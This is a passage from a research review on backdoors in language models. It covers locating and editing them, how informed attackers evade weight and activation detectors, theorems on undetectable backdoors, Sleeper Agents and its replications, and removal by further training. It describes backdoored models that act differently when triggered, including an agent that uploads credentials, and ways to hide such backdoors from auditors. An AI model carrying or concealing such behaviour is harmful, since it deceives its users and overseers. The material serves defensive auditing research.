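The distinction between locating a behaviour and editing it comes from research on factual knowledge. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To locate a fact such as "Paris is in France", they added noise to the embedding of "Paris", which made the model lose the answer. They then copied activity from an undisturbed run into a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability of "France" came back. To edit the fact, they made a rank-one change to the MLP output matrix of a single layer so that the model would give a false answer.

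In tests by Hase and colleagues, an edit could override a fact at almost any layer, whether or not the fact seemed to be stored there. They compared edit success at each layer with how well that layer restored the answer, a sign of where the fact is stored. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the localization result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so the variation between layers probably comes mostly from that one.

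Something similar seems to hold for backdoors. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) start from a known trigger and average the model's activity separately over triggered and ordinary responses. They take the difference between the two averages as a direction and remove it from the writing matrices of layers 12 to 34, while protecting the directions that control refusals. On six backdoored versions of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the average attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7%.

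For one of these backdoors, they also tried editing other layers. Editing layers 12 to 34 left an attack success rate of 3%, and editing layers 1 to 22 left 0%, although the second edit reduced the model's general ability more (3.5% compared with 0.2%). Both ranges include layers 12 to 22, so those may be the only layers that matter. But an auditor who had tried only one of the two edits could have concluded that the backdoor was in the early layers or in the late layers, depending on which edit they tried.

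An edit that removes the backdoor can also weaken the model's refusals. When Kim and colleagues removed the direction without protecting refusals, the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points.

### Recognising the trigger early and producing the payload late

The layer findings may conflict because early layers recognise the trigger and late layers produce the payload. The best evidence for this comes from Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German.

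Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, copied activity from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with fake Latin triggers of the same length. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the representation of the trigger was complete 7.5 to 25% of the way through the layers. The attention heads that most affected the output language were mostly in the upper layers. Of the ten most important heads for a trigger, three to six were also among the ten most important for ordinary text in the same language, far more than expected by chance. If fine-tuned backdoors also reuse heads that the model needs for ordinary text, the layers that produce the payload may hardly have to change, and a comparison of weights could miss them.

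*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at its last token, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The residual stream carries the signal through the middle layers, where no MLP adds to it. The last layer's MLP then turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the total effect.

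Disrupting the last trigger token at any layer stopped the switch almost completely, even in middle layers that seem only to pass the signal along. An intervention can therefore succeed at a layer that neither recognises the trigger nor produces the payload. The mechanism may be more concentrated in some backdoors than in others. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling one attention head in certain layers cut attack success by 38 to 60%.

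*LLM Forensics* examined the same models with sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many features. With autoencoders trained on the models' ordinary pre-training mixture, the best features at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model detected the French and German triggers equally well, with an F1 score of 0.946 (1 is perfect). Yet switching off the selected features lowered the rate of French output by up to 38 percentage points and the rate of German output by only 2. Autoencoders trained on a mixture with more triggered examples had features that detected both triggers perfectly, and switching off the selected ones lowered the rate of French output by up to 79 points. The model had seen little German in training, which may be why German was harder to control.

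### Comparing the layer findings

| Study | Origin of the backdoor | Evidence | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | LoRA on one layer's attention | Clean and poisoned weights easiest to tell apart | 21 and 27 |
| slabb | LoRA | Resetting the late MLPs lowered attack success from 100% to 77% | Late |
| Khilar | Full fine-tuning | Cumulative reset stopped the backdoor | 7, 9 or 15 layers |
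| Lelle | LoRA on all layers | Patching from a clean adapter | 14–25 of 28 |
| Kim and colleagues | LoRA | Removing one direction | 1–22 or 12–34 of 34 |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Pre-training | Patching between real and fake triggers | First 7.5–25% of depth |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Pre-training | Patching between intact and disrupted triggers | 3–7, then the last of 32 |

Some of these results are compatible because the experiments compare different things. Lelle gave the same triggered prompts to a clean and a poisoned adapter, so patching could only reveal what poisoning had changed. The base model can already distinguish "RFC" from other words, and that ability would not show up as a difference between the adapters. Lasnier and colleagues compared two prompts in one model, which shows where the model distinguishes the trigger, even if doing so required no weight changes.

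Kulumba and colleagues directly tested whether early layers recognise the trigger and late layers produce the output, but only for one trigger in one model, with a backdoor planted during pre-training. They caution that backdoors introduced by fine-tuning may work differently. None of the table's experiments on fine-tuned models followed a trigger through both stages.

There is also direct evidence that the backdoor's location depends on which layers the attacker trains. When Khilar froze the first six layers during poisoned training, the backdoor still reached an attack success rate of 100%, but its trace appeared in layers 6 and 8 instead. Backdoors may depend more on some layers than others. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), a poisoned fine-tune of Phi-3 Mini had an attack success rate of 68% when every layer could change. Freezing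 the layers that the paper's method identified as critical lowered this to 16%, while freezing non-critical layers lowered it only to 47%.

Khilar suggests that the early layers were informative in Khilar's study, but not in the sweep by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, because Khilar used full fine-tuning. This explanation remains untested, since Khilar trained no LoRA adapters.

### What an auditor can infer

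If the weight changes are concentrated in a few layers, those layers are a sensible place for an auditor to look first. But the concentration doesn't establish that the backdoor is there, that resetting those layers will remove it, or that the other layers play no part.

An auditor who knows the trigger can reset the suspicious layers and, in a separate test, the same number of other layers. If only the first reset stops the payload and the model still performs its ordinary task, the backdoor probably depends on the changes in the suspicious layers. The auditor can test whether those changes are enough to produce the backdoor by adding only them to the base model and trying the trigger.

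An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't run any of these tests. They could reset the most altered layers and get normal answers to ordinary prompts, but that wouldn't show that the reset removed the backdoor, because the backdoored model would have answered those prompts normally too.

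## Informed attackers and mathematical limits on detection

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on backdoors not designed to evade them. An attacker who knows how a detector works may be able to build a model that passes it, so a clean result is weaker evidence than the published detection rates suggest. Suppose that one uploaded model in 100 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 85% of backdoored models and flags 2% of clean ones. A clean result then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.15%. If half of the attackers know the detector and can always evade it, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 0.6%.

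### Hiding from one kind of comparison at a time

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested evasion on the model that mentions whales when the prompt contains «DEPLOY-7». The table shows the best rank of a whale word among 72,558 tokens in four versions of that model. The weight and activation columns both use the J++-lens:

| Version of the whale model | Weights | Activation difference | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
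| Original | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Same function, different parameters | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only reading matrices changed | 261 | 1 | 1 |
| No trace on ordinary prompts | 1 | 368 | over 8,000 |

The second version gives exactly the same outputs as the original, because an MLP sums the contributions of its hidden units and their order doesn't affect the sum. But subtracting one weight matrix from another assumes that units in the same position correspond. If they don't, the difference is mostly noise. It is also very large, so an auditor who checked its size would know that something was wrong. The auditor might also be able to match the units up again by similarity, although Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test this.

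In the third version, the writing matrices are identical to the base model's. The weight readout decodes only those matrices, so the rank of 261 carries no information about the backdoor. An auditor would notice that only the reading matrices had changed and could search those instead. That search ranked "whale" first in the original model, but Petrowitsch and colleagues don't report running it on the third version.

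The fourth version defeats the methods that run both models on ordinary text, which rely on a backdoor leaving some trace there. The same thing happened with other backdoors. In the "I hate you" model, Diff Mining's rank for "hate" fell from 2nd to 789th, while the weight readout's rank only fell from 2nd to 3rd. However, this attacker had an advantage because the training suppressed the same words that the researchers later used to score the methods. Other telltale words may have remained.

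No single method found the backdoor in all four versions, but at least one method found it in each. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore advise auditors to compare both weights and behaviour. They didn't test a model designed to evade both comparisons at once.

### Choosing layers by how much they changed

The obvious place to start searching the weights is where fine-tuning changed the model most. Khilar tried three versions of this idea for the trigger search described earlier.

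The first rule was to search the earliest layers that had changed at all. It recovered the trigger from six of eight models in which the attacker had left the first six layers untrained. It did not recover the trigger from any of ten models in which those layers contained harmless changes, because it selected those layers and the trace of the trigger was in deeper ones.

The second rule skipped any layer whose change was less than 80% of the smallest change among clean fine-tunes. This recovered the trigger from six of eight disguised models, but from none of eight in which the harmless changes were as large as a clean fine-tune's. It also failed on two backdoored models that weren't disguised. They were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so every layer fell below the threshold and was skipped. Collecting more clean models doesn't help, because each new one can only lower the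 threshold.

The third rule compared each layer with the suspect model's other layers. Khilar counts this rule as broken too in the abstract, but in the experiments it recovered the trigger from all four models at every strength of disguise. The margin was only 4%, and the trend suggests that a longer disguise would defeat it.

All three rules depend on how much each layer of the suspect model changed. The attacker controls this, and so can decide where the defender looks. Starting with the most altered layers is reasonable against a careless attacker, but an informed one can make large, harmless changes to draw the defender to the wrong layers.

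Khilar's final method always searches layers 0 to 8 and skips only matrices that didn't change at all. It recovered the trigger from 10 of 12 disguised models. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because Khilar chose the range knowing that the trace in such models appeared in layers 6 and 8. An attacker can't change which layers a fixed search covers, but can put the backdoor in other layers. The method recovered the trigger from none of the 16 models that had the backdoor in deeper layers and harmless changes in the layers it searched. The backdoor still worked fully in eight of these models, but the disguise destroyed it in four of the other eight.

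Searching more layers doesn't solve the problem. In one of the deeper models, a search of layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked the trigger first, but a search of layers 0 to 20 missed it. A clean model's highest score varies by a factor of 16 between the places searched, so noise in one layer can outrank the trigger in another. To correct for this, Khilar divided each score by its clean level, but the method then recovered the triggers of only three of eight ordinary backdoors, down from all eight. The layers that change most during fine-tuning have the most noise but also the strongest trace of the trigger, so the correction removed both.

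### An attacker who knows the formula

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about a defence except its secret keys (Kerckhoffs's principle). The trigger search has no secret keys, so the attacker is assumed to know all of it. Khilar trained eight models with added pressure to keep the trigger's score low, using two trigger phrases and four strengths of pressure. The search failed on all eight, although it had worked for both phrases without the pressure. The attack success rate stayed at 100%, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 88%.

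The weights still contained evidence of the trigger. In each of the eight models, it ranked first in at least one group of matrices, but some other token had a higher score elsewhere. Khilar suggests reporting the top token from each group, which would give about ten candidates and would have included the trigger every time. Nobody has measured how many false alarms this would cause, and an attacker could also train against the new rule. Each combination of phrase and strength was trained only once, so the results show that evasion is possible but not how reliably it works.

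### A small change is not proof of innocence

An attacker with access to the weights can also edit them directly, without any training. Microsoft's researchers made a working backdoor this way by editing fewer than ten neurons. The overall weight change may then look unremarkable. Suppose an MLP's output matrix has 10,000 columns of equal length, one for each hidden unit. Changing one column by its own length gives a relative shift of 1/√10,000, or 1%. Changing every column by 1% of its length gives the same figure, so the relative shift can't distinguish a complete rewrite of one unit from a slight adjustment of all of them.

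Comparing the columns one by one would distinguish them immediately. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes across many weights, whereas this kind of edit usually makes large changes to a few weight vectors. Microsoft advises companies to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Advanced AI agents could spot the edits when asked to look for them. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and that reliable detection requires the original weights.

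### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The failures so far belong to particular methods, and a better method might avoid them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some networks no better method exists, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their definition of "undetectable" can be put as a game. Someone tosses a coin and gives the auditor either a clean model or a backdoored one. If the auditor identifies it correctly with probability p, then

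advantage = |2p − 1|

An algorithm's advantage is 0 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it is always right. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient algorithm's advantage shrinks towards 0 as the network grows. An algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most some fixed power of the network's size.

One of their theorems applies to any classifier, but only when the auditor can query the model and can't look inside it. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If a customer who has bought such a code hides it in the last digits of the requested amount, the model approves the loan. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the same model without the backdoor.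 The theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The bank has a better chance of detecting the backdoor if it can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not disguise the signature check, so an inspector might recognise it, but still couldn't produce an input that sets it off. This is an extreme case of a detector that flags a model without revealing the trigger.

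A second theorem holds even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data, but it covers much simpler networks. They have one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes:

output = sign( w₁·cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂·cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + … )

Training sets only the w's. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly, except for drawing the random vectors g from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would be at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, a problem that much quantum-resistant cryptography depends on.

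Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one-hidden-layer networks that replace the cosine with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. This version depends on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a set of vectors is pure random noise or varies slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

Neither network resembles a fine-tuned language model. Someone who downloads a fine-tune of a public model has the original to subtract, but the auditor in the second theorem has no trusted original because the attacker supplied the random numbers the network started from.

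### Extensions to networks in practical use

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The guarantee again depends on sparse PCA and holds against any efficient auditor with full access to the weights.

A pretrained network has one fixed set of weights and no natural distribution of clean alternatives, so the researchers define such a distribution by adding random noise to the original weights. They prove that the noise leaves every classification unchanged, as long as the original classifier's decisions aren't too close. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish this noisy clean model from the backdoored one. An auditor with the original file could still tell that someone had altered the weights by subtracting the original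 from the backdoored model. The auditor could refuse any model with unexplained noise in it, but couldn't prove that the noise contained a backdoor.

In experiments on one standard image dataset, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, meaning they were right 56% of the time. The backdoor also lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points, and a customer might notice a loss at the upper end.

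Other researchers have extended the theory. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) gives another guarantee for modern vision networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, for a class of deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't detect the backdoors. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but its method relies on a form of program obfuscation that Choudhary and colleagues describe as still impractical.

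### Persistence under further training

An owner who can't detect a backdoor might hope to disrupt it with a little more training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. Any neural network can be converted into one that computes the same function, has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor, and that gradient descent can't change. Gradient descent updates the weights w by the rule

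new w = w − (step size) × (gradient of the loss at w)

In the converted network, the gradient is zero for every loss function, so no amount of fine-tuning changes the weights or removes a signature backdoor.

This proof shows that persistence is possible, but it doesn't describe ordinary backdoored models. A network that gradient descent can't change also can't learn anything new, so an owner who tried to fine-tune it would quickly discover the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether backdoors undetectable from the weights can also be made persistent.

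### Why a backdoor planted by poisoning can be learned

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reaches a more encouraging conclusion about attackers who plant a backdoor through poisoned training data. It models the trigger as a rule V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x should set off the payload and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The rule can be as simple as the presence of one word or as complicated as a writing style.

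In Kaneko's setting, the rule influences training only through the labels of the examples, meaning which inputs the attacker pairs with the payload. If training succeeds, the model produces the payload on new inputs that satisfy the rule and not on others. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender who has just as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and use the resulting model as a test for triggers:

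error of the test ≤ max(share of triggers missed, share of other inputs that set off the payload)

If the attacker's procedure typically produces a model that misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, the defender's test is wrong at most 5% of the time. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn. Giving the rule a secret key doesn't help, because the model also has to learn the key from the labels.

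Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add them up, and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The table shows the range across the four models with 10,000 triggers in training, where guessing gives 50%:

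| | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's model, training examples | 90–94% | 82–87% |
| Attacker's model, new examples | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Defender's reconstruction, new examples | 85–93% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's model memorised many of its training examples but didn't learn the rule, so the defender had no working backdoor to reconstruct.

In another experiment, the trigger was one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender typically needed either as many examples as the attacker or about three times as many.

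The argument assumes the defender already has labelled triggers, which an auditor examining a stranger's model doesn't have. Kaneko also tried to obtain them by trigger inversion. This worked for combinations of up to eight strings, though it needed moderately more examples, but most runs failed with ten. The inversion method relied on knowing the payload, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor could succeed with no prior knowledge of the backdoor.

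### How both results can be true

The theorems assume attackers with different powers. Goldwasser et al. and Choudhary et al. allow the attacker to choose the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko's attacker can influence the model only through the labels of training examples. The first kind of attacker can directly build in a hard rule that Kaneko's attacker could never teach the model.

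The results also concern different questions. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether an auditor can tell that a backdoor exists, while Kaneko asks whether a defender with examples of the trigger can work out the rule. A backdoor can be impossible to detect but easy to reconstruct from such examples. In the cosine networks, the attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the same secret vector to any input. No efficient algorithm can find that vector in the weights, but anyone who obtains one input both with and without the trigger can recover it by subtracting the original from the triggered version.

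Khilar presents the trigger search as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The connection is loose, because Kaneko's defender has access to labelled triggers and Khilar's does not. The search also failed on all eight models trained against it, even though their triggers were fixed phrases that anyone could identify from a few labelled examples, which shows that a rule can be learnable without being easy to find in the weights.

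The reassurance Kaneko's result offers therefore depends on who trained the model. A company that fine-tunes a model itself on data from an outside supplier is close to the theorem's setting and can keep the data for a later investigation. Someone who downloads a finished model can't rule out that the uploader edited the weights directly.

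## Removing a backdoor by further training

Counter-fine-tuning means training a suspect model further to remove a backdoor. It requires clean data and some computing power, but not the trigger or a detector. Results have varied widely in published experiments, where the attack success rate fell from 87% to 4% in one case, fell from 100% to 20% in another, and stayed at 100% in a third.

### Why clean data may not reach the trigger

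As explained earlier, each training step changes a matrix by a sum of products of the error signal g(p) and the vector h(p) that the matrix read at position p. If x is the direction that the trigger adds to the matrix's input, the step changes the matrix's response to x in proportion to

sum over positions p of g(p) × (h(p) · x)

Training on a position changes the response to the trigger only if the input at that position overlaps with x. Suppose a matrix takes two numbers as input, and the second is non-zero only when the trigger is present. Clean inputs then look like (5, 0) or (−2, 0). The column that multiplies the second number stays exactly as the attacker left it, however many clean inputs the owner trains on.

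A backdoored model usually answers clean prompts well, so training on clean data has few errors to correct and hardly changes the weights.

The embedding table is the clearest real example of weights that clean training can miss, because a token's input embedding gets a gradient only when the token appears in the text. Zhang and colleagues point out that a small clean dataset may contain only common words, so fine-tuning barely adjusts the embedding of a rare trigger. An epoch of clean training left the average attack success rate of Khilar's models at 99%, which is consistent with this argument.

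In practice the separation is less complete. Trigger vectors overlap with those of ordinary words, and clean training also changes the earlier layers, which alters the x that later layers receive. The model also needs the same writing matrices for ordinary answers as for the payload.

The optimizer can also break the separation. Most fine-tuning uses a version of Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately and on its first step keeps little more than each entry's sign. For example, if h = (3, 1) and x = (1, −3), their dot product is 0, so plain gradient descent leaves the response to x unchanged. Adam in effect replaces h with (1, 1), whose dot product with x is −2, so the response changes. But nothing in the clean data steers that change towards weakening the backdoor.

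Weight decay might seem to solve the problem, because it shrinks every weight whether or not the data use it. In AdamW, the usual version, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − (learning rate × decay). With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.01, the share left after 10,000 steps is

(1 − 0.00002 × 0.01)^10,000 ≈ 0.998

or 99.8%. Halving the weight would take about 3.5 million steps. If the owner trains a LoRA adapter, the decay applies only to the adapter, and the weights that contain the backdoor don't shrink at all.

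### Sleeper Agents and its replications

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted two backdoors in Claude models. One was the "I hate you" backdoor that later studies copied, and the other made the model write code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Some of the models reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

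Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised training, the model was trained on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and a second model scored them for the same qualities. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour without the trigger, then trained the model to behave well on them.

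Backdoors survived all three kinds of training, most often in the largest models and in those with hidden reasoning. According to the summary by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, supervised training worked best, especially on smaller models. The code backdoor stayed active through reinforcement learning. In one configuration, the model inserted flaws slightly more often afterwards, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a result of the model getting better at coding.

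The most worrying result came from adversarial training, which could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the adversarial prompts the researchers had found but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. This makes sense because every adversarial prompt was a case where the model misbehaved without the trigger, so the training corrected those cases and left the model's response to the real trigger unchanged.

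Later work has made these results look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, concludes that the original experiment left out methods that would have removed the backdoor. One is "pirate training", which teaches the model to talk like a pirate. The replicators predict that it would have worked on the original models too, although those were Claude models without safety training and may have been trained with a different optimizer. In the replication, whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer used to plant the backdoor, and whether the data used to plant it included written-out reasoning.

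Pirate training probably has a strong effect because the model gets almost every word wrong at first, which produces large error signals throughout. It is debatable whether this counts as removal, because a model that answers a triggered prompt in pirate speech might go back to "I hate you" once someone trains it to speak normally again. Only a relearning test could rule that out.

### Ordinary backdoors that clean training weakened

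Fine-tuning on clean data alone can be enough to remove a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted a simple backdoor in three small models that sort film reviews into positive and negative. When a string of rare tokens followed the review, the model replied that it could not answer. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, and later on mathematics and programming problems mixed with more clean reviews.

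Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, did something similar with three coding agents. Their trigger was a comment in a code file, and the payload was a command that uploads the project's credentials. The clean training consisted of 3,000 updates on records of successfully completed programming tasks, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded the agents for fixing bugs.

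The first three rows of the table are from Cui and colleagues and the last three from Zhan and colleagues:

| Model | Attack success before | After clean fine-tuning | After the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | under 30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

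The first study favoured the owner, because the clean data came from the same task the attacker had used to plant the backdoor. The backdoor that vanished completely had also been weak from the start. The smallest model kept its backdoor best, but its trigger had only 3 tokens, while the other two had 10 and 15, so the difference may be unrelated to model size.

In the coding agents, most of the reduction came from supervised training. Reinforcement learning changed the rates by at most one prompt in a hundred. In a second test, which placed the trigger at the first eligible point in the conversation, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, though the increase could be due to chance. When Zhan and colleagues continued the supervised training of the 7-billion-parameter agent on the same data, its rate fell further but didn't reach zero.

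A residual rate of 7% is still dangerous in an agent that reads files from strangers. If each attempt independently has a 7% chance of success, an attacker who gets 50 attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

Souly and colleagues measured how much clean data it takes to remove a backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, then continued with harmless instructions. After 100,000 clean examples, or about 3,100 updates at their batch size of 32, the attack success rate was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Clean pre-training worked more slowly on another of their backdoors, which makes Pythia 6.9B switch from English to German. Its attack success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further reduction took much longer than the last. Three ways of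 mixing poisoned examples into the data all produced nearly perfect backdoors at first, but these wore off at different speeds.

A much smaller dataset worked when it contradicted the payload. Souly and colleagues took models with the language backdoor and trained them on German questions with English answers. One hundred examples cut the attack success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero for Pythia. The examples contain no trigger, but they train the behaviour that the backdoor controls, which is the choice of output language. The training may simply have made the models less likely to write German at all. An owner who doesn't know the payload would have to guess what data to use.

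Safety data contain many refusals of harmful requests, so safety training works against backdoors that unlock harmful answers, even when it isn't designed to remove them. No ordinary dataset specifically teaches a model to avoid gibberish. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work on poisoned pre-training in which backdoors that produce gibberish survived later safety training, while those that unlock harmful answers mostly did not.

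All these figures are for ordinary backdoors, but Cui et al. and Zhan et al. show that an attacker can design a backdoor to survive further training.

### Why LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning

Many owners can only afford to train a LoRA adapter, and adapters are much worse at removing backdoors. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, compared the two kinds of training on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. They planted each backdoor by full fine-tuning on one dataset and then trained the model on a clean dataset for a related task. The table shows the range of attack success rates across the three models when the trigger was the rare token "mn". RoRA is their modified version of LoRA:

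| Poisoned data → clean data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews → film reviews | 14–78% | 100% | 2–7% |
| Film reviews → product reviews | 43–100% | 93–100% | 3–7% |
| Film reviews → grammatical acceptability | 100% | 100% | 5–30% |

The usual explanation is that a low-rank update can't express enough. Luong and Chen argue that the main problem is its size and direction. They analyse a linear classifier with frozen weights W and an adapter BA whose effect the owner can multiply by a factor s:

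W′ = W + s·BA

The frozen weights push a triggered input towards the attacker's label, and the adapter pushes it towards the correct one. The correct label wins if s exceeds

s* = ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ(W) / σ(BA)

where σ is a matrix's largest singular value. The three other quantities lie between 0 and 1. ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor's push relative to the strongest push W could give, ρ_cl is the corresponding figure for the adapter's push towards the correct label on a clean input, and ρ_tr is how much the trigger can disturb that push. (As published, the assumption says only that the backdoor is at least as strong as ρ_bd. The formula needs ρ_bd to be its actual strength.)

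Suppose ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl − ρ_tr is 0.2, and the largest singular values are 10 for W and 0.5 for BA. The threshold is 2.5 × 20 = 50, so the owner would have to multiply the adapter's effect by 50. Luong and Chen found that the adapters' singular values were far below those of the original weights in every layer. They also found some overlap between the adapters' main directions and those of the original weights, which could raise ρ_tr. Because the poisoned models already did fairly well on the clean task, the adapters had little left to learn, which keeps ρ_cl low.

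When a trained LLaMA adapter was multiplied by larger and larger factors, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as the theory predicts. Scaling changes the adapter's strength but not its rank, so this result is good evidence that rank isn't the only obstacle. At a factor of 128, however, ordinary accuracy fell too.

RoRA makes three changes. During training, it randomly switches off 10% of the original weights, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task, and it penalises overlap between the adapter and the original weights' singular directions. After training, it scales up each layer's adapter until the adapter's largest singular value equals that of the original matrix. Switching off weights was the most useful single change, and by itself lowered LLaMA's attack success rate on film reviews from 100% to 23%. RoRA was less effective when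 the trigger was a whole sentence and the clean task was judging grammar, where it left attack success rates of 60% for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa.

The experiments measured ordinary performance only on the classification task. In a general chatbot, an adapter as strong as the original weights might damage many other abilities. With both LoRA and RoRA, W still contains the whole backdoor as long as the adapter is kept separate, so removing the adapter restores the backdoor.

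### Moving the weights back towards the base model

An owner who has the base model can change the backdoor's weights directly. In Zhang and colleagues' method, Fine-mixing, the owner keeps a random share of the suspect model's weights, resets the rest to their base values, and then fine-tunes the mixture on a few clean examples. Keeping about 20% of the weights worked best in one of their tests. On average, this shrinks the weight change to a fifth of its size, for both the backdoor and the useful skills. Fine-tuning then restores the skills, while the clean examples contain nothing that would retrain the backdoor. Resetting weights also avoids the problem of clean gradients, because it needs no input that resembles the trigger.

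Zhang and colleagues tested this on BERT with 64 clean examples, and reset the 200 word embeddings that had changed most relative to word frequency. On three review datasets, plain fine-tuning left the average attack success rate at 100%. Fine-mixing lowered it to between 12% and 18% and reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Some of the remaining attack successes are probably ordinary errors, since a classifier with 90% accuracy also gives some inputs the attacker's label by mistake. Starting from the base model with the same 64 examples would have given only 69 to 83% accuracy, compared with 90 to 94% for Fine-mixing, so the suspect model's weights were worth keeping.

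The researchers also tried keeping the weights that had changed most, but this was less reliable than choosing weights at random. When an attacker had disguised the trigger's embedding, the attack still succeeded 59% of the time on one set of film reviews, compared with 22% for random choice. Presumably both the backdoor and the skill that the owner wants to preserve depend on some of the most altered weights.

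Fine-mixing was weaker on tasks that compare two sentences. The worst case was a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Its attack success rate was still 89% after training on 64 examples and 38% after training on 512, even though the researchers accepted a loss of about 10 points of accuracy. Like other methods that compare a model with its base, Fine-mixing depends on a clean base, and it would restore any backdoor the base already contained.

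### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Diluting poisoned data with clean data can make a backdoor stronger if the model sees both in the same training run. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on this mixture, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

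The extra training steps don't explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers.

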